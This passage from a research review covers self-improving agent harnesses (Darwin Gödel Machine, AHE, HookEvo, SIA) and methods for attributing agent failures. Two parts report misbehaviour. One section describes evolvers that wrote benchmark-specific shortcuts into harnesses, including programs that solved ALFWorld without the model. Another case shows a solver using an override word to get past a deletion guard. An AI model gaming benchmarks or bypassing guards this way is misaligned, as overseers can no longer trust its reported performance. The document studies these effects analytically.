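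*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a separate framework paper, says that small or specialised agents need an outside evolver. The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B cast doubt on this as a general rule. It had the lowest starting score on every benchmark, yet its own edits roughly doubled its overall success rate on each. The gate and the grouping of failures probably helped, because the model did not have to judge its own edits or search through raw records.

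*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) removes the limits on what the agent may change. It starts from a minimal harness. The solver and evolver share the same model and harness, so a better file-search tool, for example, would help the agent both solve tasks and study its failures.

### Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of self-modified agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already tested this idea on programming in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They start with a simple coding agent that has a command line and a file editor. The agent rewrites its own code, and each new version can produce others. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system relies on test results instead of proofs.

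In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then implements the improvement in a copy of itself. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

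w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has not explored much. Suppose that one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has four children, while another solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.27, so the second is nearly three times as likely to be chosen. Every agent that has not reached a perfect score keeps some chance.

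After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the solver used o3-mini, and its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The whole-benchmark gain is a better estimate, because choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks partly selects for luck.

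Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, one bad change weakened everything that followed, and the score barely moved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, and a gate like the one in Self-Harness would probably have rejected them. The comparison with the original agent suggests that better coding agents also make better edits to themselves. However, the full system used more computation as well as a different method. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either version in the last two rows.

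The agents learned to view part of a file rather than the whole file and to replace a single passage of text. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. This last change builds test-time scaling into the harness, so part of the improvement comes from using more computation on each task.

Some improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot gained only about one point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either of two Claude models. An edit may correct a weakness that the new model does not have.

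The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for choosing parents or keeping agents. Ren and colleagues describe one of its successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses a weakness in the original rule, since an agent that is good at programming tasks may not be a good starting point for further changes.

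### SIA: editing the harness and training the model

Most of these systems don't change the model's weights. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an evolver running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chooses between editing the harness and training the solver, gpt-oss-120b. If it chooses training, it also picks the reinforcement learning method. In the three reported experiments, it edited the harness first and switched to training when the score stopped rising.

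| Task | Start | Harness edits only | Harness edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the criminal charge in a Chinese court case (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a program for graphics chips (score, higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training helped most with the chip program, where harness edits had achieved little. On the legal task, the solver wrote scripts that sorted cases into charges. Training rewarded scripts that did well on the test cases, so the 70.1% is not a held-out result. Hebbar and colleagues did not test training without harness edits, so the table cannot show whether the system needed both.

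They argue that training gives the model knowledge that no harness edit can supply, but their gene-activity example is weak support. The improvement came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. A harness edit could have added the same two lines, although the evolver never produced them. In *HarnessX*, training the model alongside the harness added 4.7 points over harness edits alone.

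Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the weights both adapt to the same scoring program and to each other, so the pair can score well and then fail when either changes. Training could also make a harness edit harder to undo, because a model trained with the new harness may no longer work as well with the old one.

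## When editing everything beats editing one thing

A unified evolver has its clearest advantage when a repair needs two parts that work together, such as a record of what the solver has done and a check that reads it. Whether it does better in general is less clear, because most comparisons with single-artifact methods also change several other things. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison. Its system, AHE, starts from the same coding harness as ACE and Training-Free GRPO, which change only prompt text.

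### How AHE works

AHE stores the harness as seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agent configurations and long-term memory. *Middleware* is code that runs at fixed points in the agent's loop, such as after a tool returns or before the next model call. It can add a warning or block an action even if the solver no longer follows the relevant rule. The evolver saves each edit separately, so the system can undo one without losing the others.

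The starting harness has only a short prompt and a command-line tool. GPT-5.4 serves as the solver, the evolver and the agent that analyses trajectories. A round has four main steps:

1. Attempt. The solver tries each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 twice. If one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the evolver can look for the point where they diverged.
2. Check the last predictions. The system compares the results with what the evolver predicted for its previous edits, and undoes edits that did not work.
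3. Condense. The analysing agent writes a report on each task, with the cause of the failure or the reason for the success, and then an overview of all the tasks. The evolver starts with the overview, opens individual reports for detail, and can check both against the original trajectories.
4. Edit. The evolver groups failures by cause and chooses which files to change. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to repair, the tasks it might break, and why it chose this kind of file.

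The evolver cannot change the model's settings, the scoring program or the old records, and its instructions forbid solutions written for particular tasks. If a failure persists for two rounds despite edits to one kind of file, the evolver is instructed to undo those edits and change another kind of file. AHE ran for ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, and returned the version with the highest score.

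### From advice to enforcement

In one task, the solver had to write a program that renders an image. In both attempts, it produced a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while cleaning up, even though the prompt already advised against destroying finished work. The evolver added a more specific rule to the prompt and a guard to the command-line tool. After a successful final check, the guard records the output files and blocks commands that would delete them. With these changes, both attempts passed.

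The solver could override the guard with a special word. In another task, it set up a working web server and then used the override to delete the page the server was meant to show. The evolver removed the override for finished outputs. It also noticed that the solver ignored middleware warnings at the end of a tool's output, so it repeated them at the start of the next model call. With these two edits, the overall score rose from 73.0% to its peak of 77.0%.

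The evolver added the image task's rule and guard together, so this case does not show whether the guard alone would have been enough. A prompt-only method could not have written the guard.

### Results from the same starting point

The table shows pass@1 in percent, with OpenAI's hand-built Codex CLI for comparison.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7 | 78.2 | 51.7 |
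| ACE | 68.9 | 78.2 | 48.9 |
| Training-Free GRPO | 72.3 | 79.4 | 55.6 |
| AHE | 77.0 | 88.2 | 53.3 |
| Codex CLI | 71.9 | 80.0 | 56.7 |

AHE's lead comes from the medium tasks. On the hard ones, Training-Free GRPO and Codex CLI both did better.

The starting harness passed 124 of 178 trials (two attempts at each of 89 tasks), and AHE passed 137. The percentages for ACE and Training-Free GRPO are consistent with three attempts per task, but scaled to 178 trials they would be about 123 and 129 passes. On that scale, AHE passed about eight more trials than Training-Free GRPO, the better of the two prompt-only methods.

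AHE's evolution and scoring used the same 89 tasks, so its score, like Meta-Harness's on this benchmark, is not a held-out result. Taking the best of ten rounds also makes it more likely that the score is partly due to luck.

### Adding one part at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Lin and colleagues took single parts of the finished AHE harness and put each into the starting harness:

| Part added | Success (%) | Change (points) | Passes on a scale of 178 | Hard tasks (%) |
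|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | | 124 | 51.7 |
| Memory | 75.3 | +5.6 | 134 | 63.3 |
| Tools | 73.0 | +3.3 | 130 | 46.7 |
| Middleware | 71.9 | +2.2 | 128 | 50.0 |
| System prompt | 67.4 | −2.3 | 120 | 46.7 |
| All of them | 77.0 | +7.3 | 137 | 53.3 |

The memory alone came within three trials of the full system and beat it by ten points on hard tasks. The memory contained 12 lessons, while the command-line tool had grown to 1,364 lines of code.

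These differences are uncertain, and another run could easily put the parts in a different order. All the single-part scores correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 89, so each version probably had only one attempt per task. If so, memory gained about five tasks, tools three and middleware two, while the system prompt lost two.

The result for the system prompt is also weak evidence against prompt-only methods. AHE's evolver wrote those 79 lines for a harness that had the other parts, and Lin and colleagues note that the solver needs those parts to carry out some of the rules. A prompt-only evolver would have written a different prompt. The test also doesn't show that code is better than text, because the memory that helped most is text.

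### Parts that overlap and parts that need each other

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full system's 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, saying that the memory, middleware and system prompt all lead the solver to recheck finished work and together waste steps on long tasks.

But the full system also includes the system prompt, which lowered the score on its own and brings the sum of the separate changes down to 8.8 points. The full system's gain differs from that sum by only 1.5 points, or about three trials in 178. On the hard tasks, memory gained seven trials out of 60 and the other three parts together lost seven, so adding them predicts no change. The full system gained one trial. The parts may still interfere with each other, but these scores aren't enough to establish it.

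For two parts a and b, the interaction is

I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

where v is the success rate with the parts in brackets. Suppose that the starting score is 50%. If a memory entry and a tool repair the same five tasks in every hundred, either alone gives 55%, and so do both together. The interaction is 55 − 55 − 55 + 50 = −5, because the parts overlap. Now suppose that one edit records which options a shopper has chosen and another blocks the purchase if an option is missing. Neither helps alone, but together they give 55%. The interaction is 55 − 50 − 50 + 50 = +5, because the parts need each other.

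Adding parts one at a time can therefore miss parts that work only in combination. Removing them one at a time from a finished harness reveals such parts but can miss overlapping ones. *Harness^2* (2026) reports a removal test on coding, web and office tasks. The improved harness scored 80.8, compared with 72.4 for the original. Removing the skills lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing the scripts by 3.7 and removing the prompts by 1.5. These losses sum to 10.5 points, more than the total gain of 8.4, which suggests that some of the parts depended on each other, although the 2.1-point difference is also small.

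*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the effect of removing a part holds only for the configuration tested, and that researchers can estimate how parts interact by testing combinations of them. AHE's four parts have 16 possible combinations, and Lin and colleagues tested six.

### Predicting repairs and regressions

The predictions attached to AHE's edits were much more accurate for repairs than for regressions. About a third of the predicted repairs happened (33.7%, compared with 6.5% for random predictions), and the evolver had predicted about half of the repairs that happened (51.4%, compared with 10.6%).

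Over nine rounds, the evolver also predicted 43 times that a task would regress, and it was right five times. It missed another 40 regressions. Its predictions were only about twice as good as chance. The evolver could often explain why an edit should help, but it rarely predicted what else the edit would break.

Editing everything may work better than editing one part, partly because an edit to one part can cause regressions in others. The survey *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that this can happen when the edit changes the part's output or shared state. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a skill that fixed its target task but broke two unrelated ones.

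### Other tasks and other models

The harness AHE developed on Terminal-Bench solved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified without further edits, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of two problems out of 500. ACE and Training-Free GRPO, also using what they had learned on Terminal-Bench, scored 74.6% and 74.2%. AHE's clearer benefit was that it used 12% fewer tokens than the starting harness and 32% fewer than ACE.

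On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harness also helped models other than the one that wrote it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at a lower reasoning setting than the one AHE had used, and the same at a higher one. But these tests used the same 89 tasks, so they cannot show whether the edits would help with new ones.

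*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on this point. It presents a version of AHE's loop that can edit the prompt, middleware, memory and tools. For each of eight programming languages, the system learned from 20 tasks and was tested on 50 held-out ones. It improved on a minimal harness in most of the 24 combinations of language and model, but gained almost nothing in Python or with GPT-5-mini. The gains came mostly from fixing avoidable procedural mistakes, such as submitting code that does not compile, so the system had little to fix where the solver seldom made them.

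### What else differs between the methods

Part of AHE's lead over ACE and Training-Free GRPO could come from differences other than what each method may edit. AHE has a separate agent for diagnosis and undoes edits that don't have the effects it predicted. It also ran for ten rounds of 178 trials, and Lin and colleagues do not report giving the other methods the same budget.

AHE's evolver also had outside help at the start. One agent studied the framework's source code, and another searched the web for techniques from leading coding agents, including their prompts, code and Terminal-Bench scores. Both wrote up their findings as skills for the evolver. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that this mixes learning from failures with copying solutions already fitted to the benchmark. When they removed this help and compared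 methods with equal budgets, AHE did no better than making more attempts.

The same uncertainty affects A-Evolve's lead over AWM and Meta-Harness's lead over ACE, since their evolvers also worked differently. The procedure for making edits can matter more than the parts it edits. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average score of 83.1 for its full system. The score fell to 79.5 without a map of the workflow, 77.3 without memory, and 73.4 when a generic procedure replaced the system's own rules for updating them.

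### Changing only what the evolver may edit

A fairer test keeps the loop the same and changes only what the evolver may edit. Liu and colleagues did this when they barred MemPro from editing code, but they tested only a memory program. Two other experiments come closer to a general comparison.

#### Memory alone or the whole harness

Wang and colleagues used ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The solver edits its own harness as it plays. Scores depend on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with a person. The table shows averages over 25 games with the same limit of 2,000 actions.

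| Solver | No edits | Memory only | Memory, skills, tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents almost never wrote hooks, which are rules that run automatically at certain events. Most of the extra activity was writing and running tools. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen. With memory only, it tried combinations for 1,415 actions and completed one of six levels. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it completed all six levels in 256 actions. A note in memory would not have helped much, because the model could not see the symbols accurately enough to write a correct one.

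The advantage of full permissions varied by game. Opus scored lower with full permissions than with memory alone in six games, and Terra did so in eight. Two games account for 7.6 of Terra's 12.3 extra points. The experiment limited game actions but not computation. Opus used or edited its harness about 169 times per game with full permissions and 24 times with memory alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

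#### Separate or connected edits

*HookEvo* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of editing permission within one loop. The solver is always Qwen3-4B, a small model, and each of three larger models serves as the evolver. At the narrowest level, the evolver can edit only the text of a skill. At the middle level, each edit can replace one of four separate parts: the skill, a memory, a check on actions or an explanation of tool results. At the widest level, one edit can change several pieces of code that share information. The table shows the average success rate on four benchmarks, in percent.

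| Evolver | Skill text | One separate part per edit | Connected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.9 | 34.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38.0 | 41.0 | 64.0 |

Letting the evolver edit more kinds of artifact made little difference when the artifacts stayed separate. The large gains came when it could connect them, and mainly with the strongest evolver.

The clearest example is ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. At the middle level, Sol produced a memory of what the solver was carrying and a check on the solver's actions, but the check covered only the format of each command. At the widest level, the check could read the memory and stop the solver from leaving a room before it had picked up the object it needed. Success rose from 33.3% to 95.4%. A gate that tested these two edits one at a time might reject both, because neither repairs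 anything alone.

A wide choice of edits can also lead to a simple one. On a set of command-line tasks, Sol's best harness at the widest level contained no extra code, only a written rule about which files to inspect and what to count.

The experiment is good evidence that some repairs need connected edits, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Huang and colleagues gave some runs different training tasks, and they gave Sol's widest search on a shopping benchmark more rounds than most. For Sol's widest harnesses, they also report the best test scores among the saved versions, which favours lucky versions. Without ALFWorld, Sol's average gain from skill text to connected parts would fall from 25.9 points to 11.8.

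### More freedom, more shortcuts

An evolver that can rewrite the whole harness can also write a benchmark's answers into it. Ding, Lu and colleagues studied this in *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026). The systems they examined include Meta-Harness, which can rewrite all the code, and SkillOpt, which edits only a skill document. Claude Opus 4.8 made the edits in both.

Ding and colleagues disabled any benchmark-specific shortcuts they found and gave the starting harness as much computation as the evolved one. The remaining gain is an upper limit on what could carry over to other tasks, since they may have missed some shortcuts. The table shows gains in percentage points on the tasks used for the search, for solvers with about four billion parameters.

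| Benchmark | Whole harness: total gain | Whole harness: remaining gain | Skill only: total gain | Skill only: remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60 | 4 | 46 | 26 |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 51 | 6 | 46 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Editing the whole harness always gave the larger total gain, but on ALFWorld nearly all of that gain came from shortcuts. For two even smaller solvers, Meta-Harness wrote programs that solved every ALFWorld search task without calling the model. A skill document cannot replace the solver this way, though it can contain benchmark-specific advice. On SWE-bench Verified, the wider permissions may have brought a real advantage. Meta-Harness and SkillOpt also search differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of permissions.

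### Choosing the smallest edit

An evolver with wide permissions can still start with the smallest change that addresses the cause and try a stronger one if the failure persists, as AHE did when it moved from a written rule to a guard. A small edit is easier to check and usually puts fewer other tasks at risk. Yang and colleagues' loop follows a similar pattern, typically putting lasting guidance in the prompt or memory, help that depends on the current situation in middleware, and executable support in a tool.

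The table below is inferred from these designs and cases, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. The last column applies it to the agent that can no longer read its server logs.

| Failure | Smallest artifact likely to fix it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The solver lacks a fact or rule that nearly every task needs | A line in the system prompt | The latency field has a new name |
| It lacks a lesson that only some tasks need | A memory entry | Logs from before the update use the old format |
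| It gives a working tool the wrong inputs | The tool's description | The parser needs the date of the log |
| It often gets the steps of one kind of task wrong | A skill | How to prepare a monthly latency report |
| A step with exact rules gives the wrong result | The tool's code | The parser cannot find the nested field |
| The solver knows a rule but breaks it at a predictable moment | Middleware | Block a report that lacks figures for some endpoints |
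| A side task fills the prompt with irrelevant text | A sub-agent | Search a month of raw logs for one fault |
| A check needs information that the harness does not record | Connected edits to the record and the check | Record each log's format and block the wrong parser |
| The cause is temporary or beyond the model's ability | No harness edit | The network failed once |

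## Finding the cause of a failure

An evolver needs the cause of a failure to choose the smallest sufficient edit, and a trajectory rarely shows that cause directly. An ordinary program often stops with an error where something goes wrong, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without any error message, and that an early bad decision may have visible effects only many steps later. Tracing a failure to its source is called *failure attribution*. An evolver has to find the faulty part of the harness, but most attribution benchmarks test only whether a method can identify the step that went wrong or the agent that took it.

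### What to record and how to search it

The tests with Recuris's fuller records showed that messages and tool calls alone are often not enough to identify a faulty part. Fang and colleagues recorded which lines of conversation each stored memory came from, so that they could tell whether a memory system had failed to store a fact or failed to find it later. Keeping this record raised the estimated cost of writing the memories by about 22% and had no measurable effect on the answers.

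Long trajectories may not fit in the diagnosing model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. *SAFARI*, a method presented at ICML 2026, gives the model tools to search and read parts of the trajectory, along with a short-term memory for its findings. The evolvers in Meta-Harness and AHE can also go back to the original trajectories, which matters because a summary may leave out the detail that explains the failure.

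### Causes outside the harness

Some failures need no edit to the agent at all. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), in which one agent builds a customer-support agent for a business, assigns each failed check to the first cause on this list that applies:

1. The infrastructure failed, for example because the grading program crashed. The benchmark regrades these cases and excludes them.
2. The support agent did not start, or its prompt exceeded the size limit.
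3. A rule that the task required was missing from the support agent.
4. The rules were there, but the agent never asked the customer for a decisive detail.
5. The agent crashed or ran out of time partway through.
6. The agent had all the rules and details but still reached the wrong result.

A program can apply this list without asking a model to judge. However, when two causes apply, their order in the list determines which one is recorded. If a rule is missing and the agent would have ignored it anyway, the benchmark still attributes the failure to the missing rule. It also takes repeated attempts to tell whether a wrong result in the last category was bad luck or a lasting weakness.

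### How well models find errors by reading

Researchers usually define the *decisive step* as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. According to Fang and colleagues, the best method found this step in 14.2% of cases in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs with human-verified labels. *AgenTracer* (ICLR 2026) reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at this task. The paper's small model, trained for the task, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

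Newer scores are higher but hard to interpret. Labelling failures by hand is slow, and three hand-labelled collections listed in *CatchBench* (2026) have only 170 to 204 trajectories each. *Who&When Pro* therefore labels failures automatically. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts one error, lets the run continue, and keeps the result only if the run now fails (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 failures with known decisive steps, but the inserted errors can be easy to recognise. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 found the decisive step in 58.8% of the runs of one text-game agent. A simple classifier given the reasoning from one step at a time found it in 95% to 100% of runs from that agent and another. In the text-game runs, no reasoning followed the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the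 time.

Natural failures can have a similar shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step as the cause was right 88% of the time on one set of customer-service runs and 96% on another. A model could match these scores without understanding the failures.

### Testing a suspected cause

Reading the record of a failed run can suggest a cause, but only an experiment can test it. *Replay* restores an earlier state and runs the agent again from there. *Fault injection* adds a known error to a successful run, as Who&When Pro does. *Edit-and-rerun* changes one thing in a failed run and checks whether the agent now succeeds.

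Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use edit-and-rerun to grade the models that make diagnoses. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step t and a better action a′ for it. The system restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent finish the task. It does this five times. It also restarts the agent five times with its original action a, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The score is

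(successes with a′ − successes with a) / 5

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures that the agents had repeated reliably, at 51.3 percentage points. The differences between the models were too small to rank them, and there were five failures that no model could repair. The comparison with the original action is important because an agent can recover without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at a random step and corrected nothing, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. A method that reruns the agent only with its correction would count such recoveries as evidence for the diagnosis.

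In one of these tasks, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found the email to the customer missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three attempts, compared with none without the change. One model changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the successes from three to none. Changes at two different steps helped, so a benchmark that accepts only one correct step would have marked a working repair as wrong.

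Agreement with other models about which step caused a failure is also a poor guide to whether a model can repair it. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models on 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but came eighth in repairs. Diagnoses of single failures are also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, it named the same step only 74% of the time.

Restarting a run from many points can show when it lost its chance of success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies this to bug fixing. One run had an estimated 88% chance of success at the start and lost it only at step 76, the last step. The first sign of trouble had appeared at step 27, so an evolver that traced the failure to that step would have been 49 steps too early.

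#### When a replay is not faithful

A replay is useful only if it restores everything that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this using tools that failed at random and a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring that too made every copy match the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the grade would not have revealed the problem.

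Several methods edit and rerun real agents. DoVer, for example, changes a plan or message at a saved point and resumes from there. The papers on these methods don't report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. Editing the record of a run also doesn't undo damage to the environment. If the agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from its message history won't bring the file back.

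Hosted models also add variation. Fang and colleagues sent one model the same prompt five times at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and got five different answers. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a suspected cause is the right one.

### Where memory loops lose their gains

Repairing one action fixes one run, but an evolver needs to change the harness for later tasks. Fang and colleagues examined whether evolvers find the right part to change and whether their repairs last. They studied EvolveMem, MemPro, GEPA and an automated research loop called AutoResearchClaw (ARC). They used GEPA to edit the prompts of MemPro's starting program, and ran ARC mainly on EvolveMem's starting system. They tested the evolvers on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and Mem-Gallery, a set of conversations with images, which they mostly replaced with captions.

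To sort the failures, they first replayed each one without changing the system. If the answer was still wrong, they gave the model the passages that contain the correct answer. If this helped, the cause lay somewhere in the memory system, and further tests showed where:

- Extraction: the system never stored the fact in a usable form.
- Retrieval: the system had stored the fact but did not give it to the model.
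- Answering: the model had the fact but still answered wrongly.

The table shows the failures that MemPro's evolver received at the start.

| Result of the test | LoCoMo | Mem-Gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on replay | 36 | 28 |
| Correct with the right passages (memory system at fault) | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong even with the right passages | 40 | 52 |
| No passages available | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 117 | 136 |

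The memory system was thus at fault in 34% of the failures on LoCoMo, 26% on Mem-Gallery and 40% (10 of 25) on LongMemEval. MemPro's evolver received all of these failures in the same form and could not distinguish the ones worth repairing.

When an agent still fails with the right passages, the cause can be a weak model, a poor prompt or a wrong grade. Four models tried the 40 LoCoMo questions that failed this way with a plain prompt, and at least one of them answered 27 correctly. When a different model graded the same held-out answers, one version's gain of 2.74 points became a loss of 0.15.

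#### Evaluation noise

*Evaluation noise* is the variation in results when the same test is repeated on an unchanged system. When Fang and colleagues retested MemPro's starting versions, 39 of the 117 failures became correct and 22 of the 345 correct answers became wrong. The score rose by only 3.7 points, but a third of the original failures disappeared without any change to the system. An evolver could have spent a round trying to fix them.

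Most of this variation came from the model writing new answers. Regrading the same answers changed 0.4% of the results, while generating new answers from the same memory changed 7.5%.

The next table shows how many accepted gains on LoCoMo were too small to distinguish from noise. Fang and colleagues set the noise threshold at twice the standard deviation of the score differences between repeated tests of the same version.

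| Method | Results that change on a retest (%) | Accepted gains within the noise |
|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | 2.7 | 7 of 14 |
| ARC, original version | 2.7 | 21 of 31 |
| MemPro | 8.7 | 22 of 23 |
| GEPA | 10.8 | 15 of 17 |

The share ranged from 50% to 96% across all the versions tested. Some of these gains may be real, but testing each edit only once is not enough to identify them.

A larger test reduces the noise. If a share ρ of N results changes between two tests, the noise limit is about

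2√(ρ/N)

For MemPro, with 154 questions and ρ = 0.087, this is 4.8 points. MemPro's later accepted edits produced lasting score changes of only 0.65 to 1.3 points. Detecting changes this small in a single test would take roughly 2,000 to 12,500 questions, more than LoCoMo has.

#### The right target and its side effects

Fang and colleagues then checked whether each edit addressed the stage that caused most of the memory failures. The table combines results for EvolveMem and the original ARC loop, with the two methods' averages shown as ranges.

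| | Edits aimed at the main stage | Other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the score | 17 of 28 | 1 of 42 |
| Failures repaired | 34–40% | 8–13% |
| Correct answers broken | 4–6% | about 5% |

Aiming an edit at the right stage made it much more likely to repair the failure, but did not make it safer. Every question shares the same search settings and answer prompt, so an edit meant for a few failures also affects many questions that the system already answers correctly. In the wider set of edits, 427 of the 499 regressions were on questions where the model received different memories after the edit. In one case, the system had correctly answered that Evan was visiting Canada. An edit to the search then pushed the memory of his road trip to Jasper out of the results, and the system answered that there was not enough information.

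The large difference in successful edits also depends heavily on one improvement, search by meaning, which was the most useful change available. All 17 came before the system had switched it on. When Fang and colleagues used the measured stage to choose EvolveMem's edits from a fixed list, the score rose by 10.5 points in the first round, compared with 4.1 when the model chose. After seven rounds the lead had narrowed to about four points, because the better diagnosis had mainly led to the same improvement sooner.

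The evolvers often targeted the wrong stage. EvolveMem addressed the wrong stage in 56 of 67 proposals, and in 18 of 34 diagnoses it blamed retrieval but proposed changing the answering stage. The original ARC loop always read the failures of the starting version, even when it was editing a later one. In 28 of 57 rounds, retrieval was no longer the main problem in the version it edited. Giving ARC the current failures barely helped. It then named the wrong stage in half of the rounds that could be scored, and the number of rounds that brought a gain rose only from 10 to 11.

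Choosing the right stage to edit is not enough if the edit is weak. With GPT-4o-mini as its evolver, EvolveMem chose the right stage in 69% of rounds and gained 2.9 points. With GPT-4o, it chose the right stage in only 30% of rounds but gained 11.9 points, because GPT-4o immediately proposed semantic search.

#### Why repairs fade

As the loops ran on, they repaired fewer questions but continued to break others. Fang and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the runs for six versions of the loops on all three benchmarks. Repairs declined in all 18 combinations, and in 16 of them the later edits broke at least as many questions as they repaired. Many of the recorded repairs were noise. When Fang and colleagues tested each of MemPro's versions three times, only 4 of 98 later repairs changed a question from wrong in all three tests to correct in all three.

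#### Three remedies

Fang and colleagues added three changes to MemPro:

- Verified feedback. The system tests each version twice and replays the failures, so the evolver can see which ones recur.
- A repair round. If an edit repairs some questions and breaks others, the evolver sees both groups and tries to narrow the edit.
- Paired acceptance. The system keeps an edit only if its lasting repairs outnumber its lasting regressions by enough.

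With verified feedback, 90% of the evolver's targets were recurring failures, up from 69%. The repair round reduced lasting regressions from 2.5 to 1.4 per edit. The table shows average results after ten rounds, with the held-out gain measured from the starting version.

| System | Accuracy on development questions (%) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original MemPro | 86.7 | 3.8 |
| Verified feedback only | 85.5 | 2.6 |
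| All three changes | 92.3 | 3.5 |

All three changes together brought no extra held-out gain here, but the results varied less between runs. The standard deviation fell from 2.0 points to 0.3, though each system had only three or four runs. In a second comparison, with five runs each and a different grader, the full system gained 4.8 points and the original gained 3.2. Testing every version twice, without the other changes, produced a gain of 2.6. These gains of about three to five points are relative to the starting memory, and it is not clear that the changes improved on what MemPro already achieved. In one recorded run, the full system's evolver used nearly three times as many tokens as the original's.

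One reason may be that few fixable failures remained. Of the 20 questions that the starting version failed in every test, the model answered only five correctly when given the right passages. Most of the other failures could not be traced to the memory, so an edit that fixed them may have worked only for those questions.

### When many parts could be at fault

The systems in the memory study had three stages in a known order, and the benchmarks identified the passages that contained the correct answer. A general evolver usually lacks both advantages. When an agent has tools, instructions and control code, the evolver rarely has a correct version of each part to swap in.

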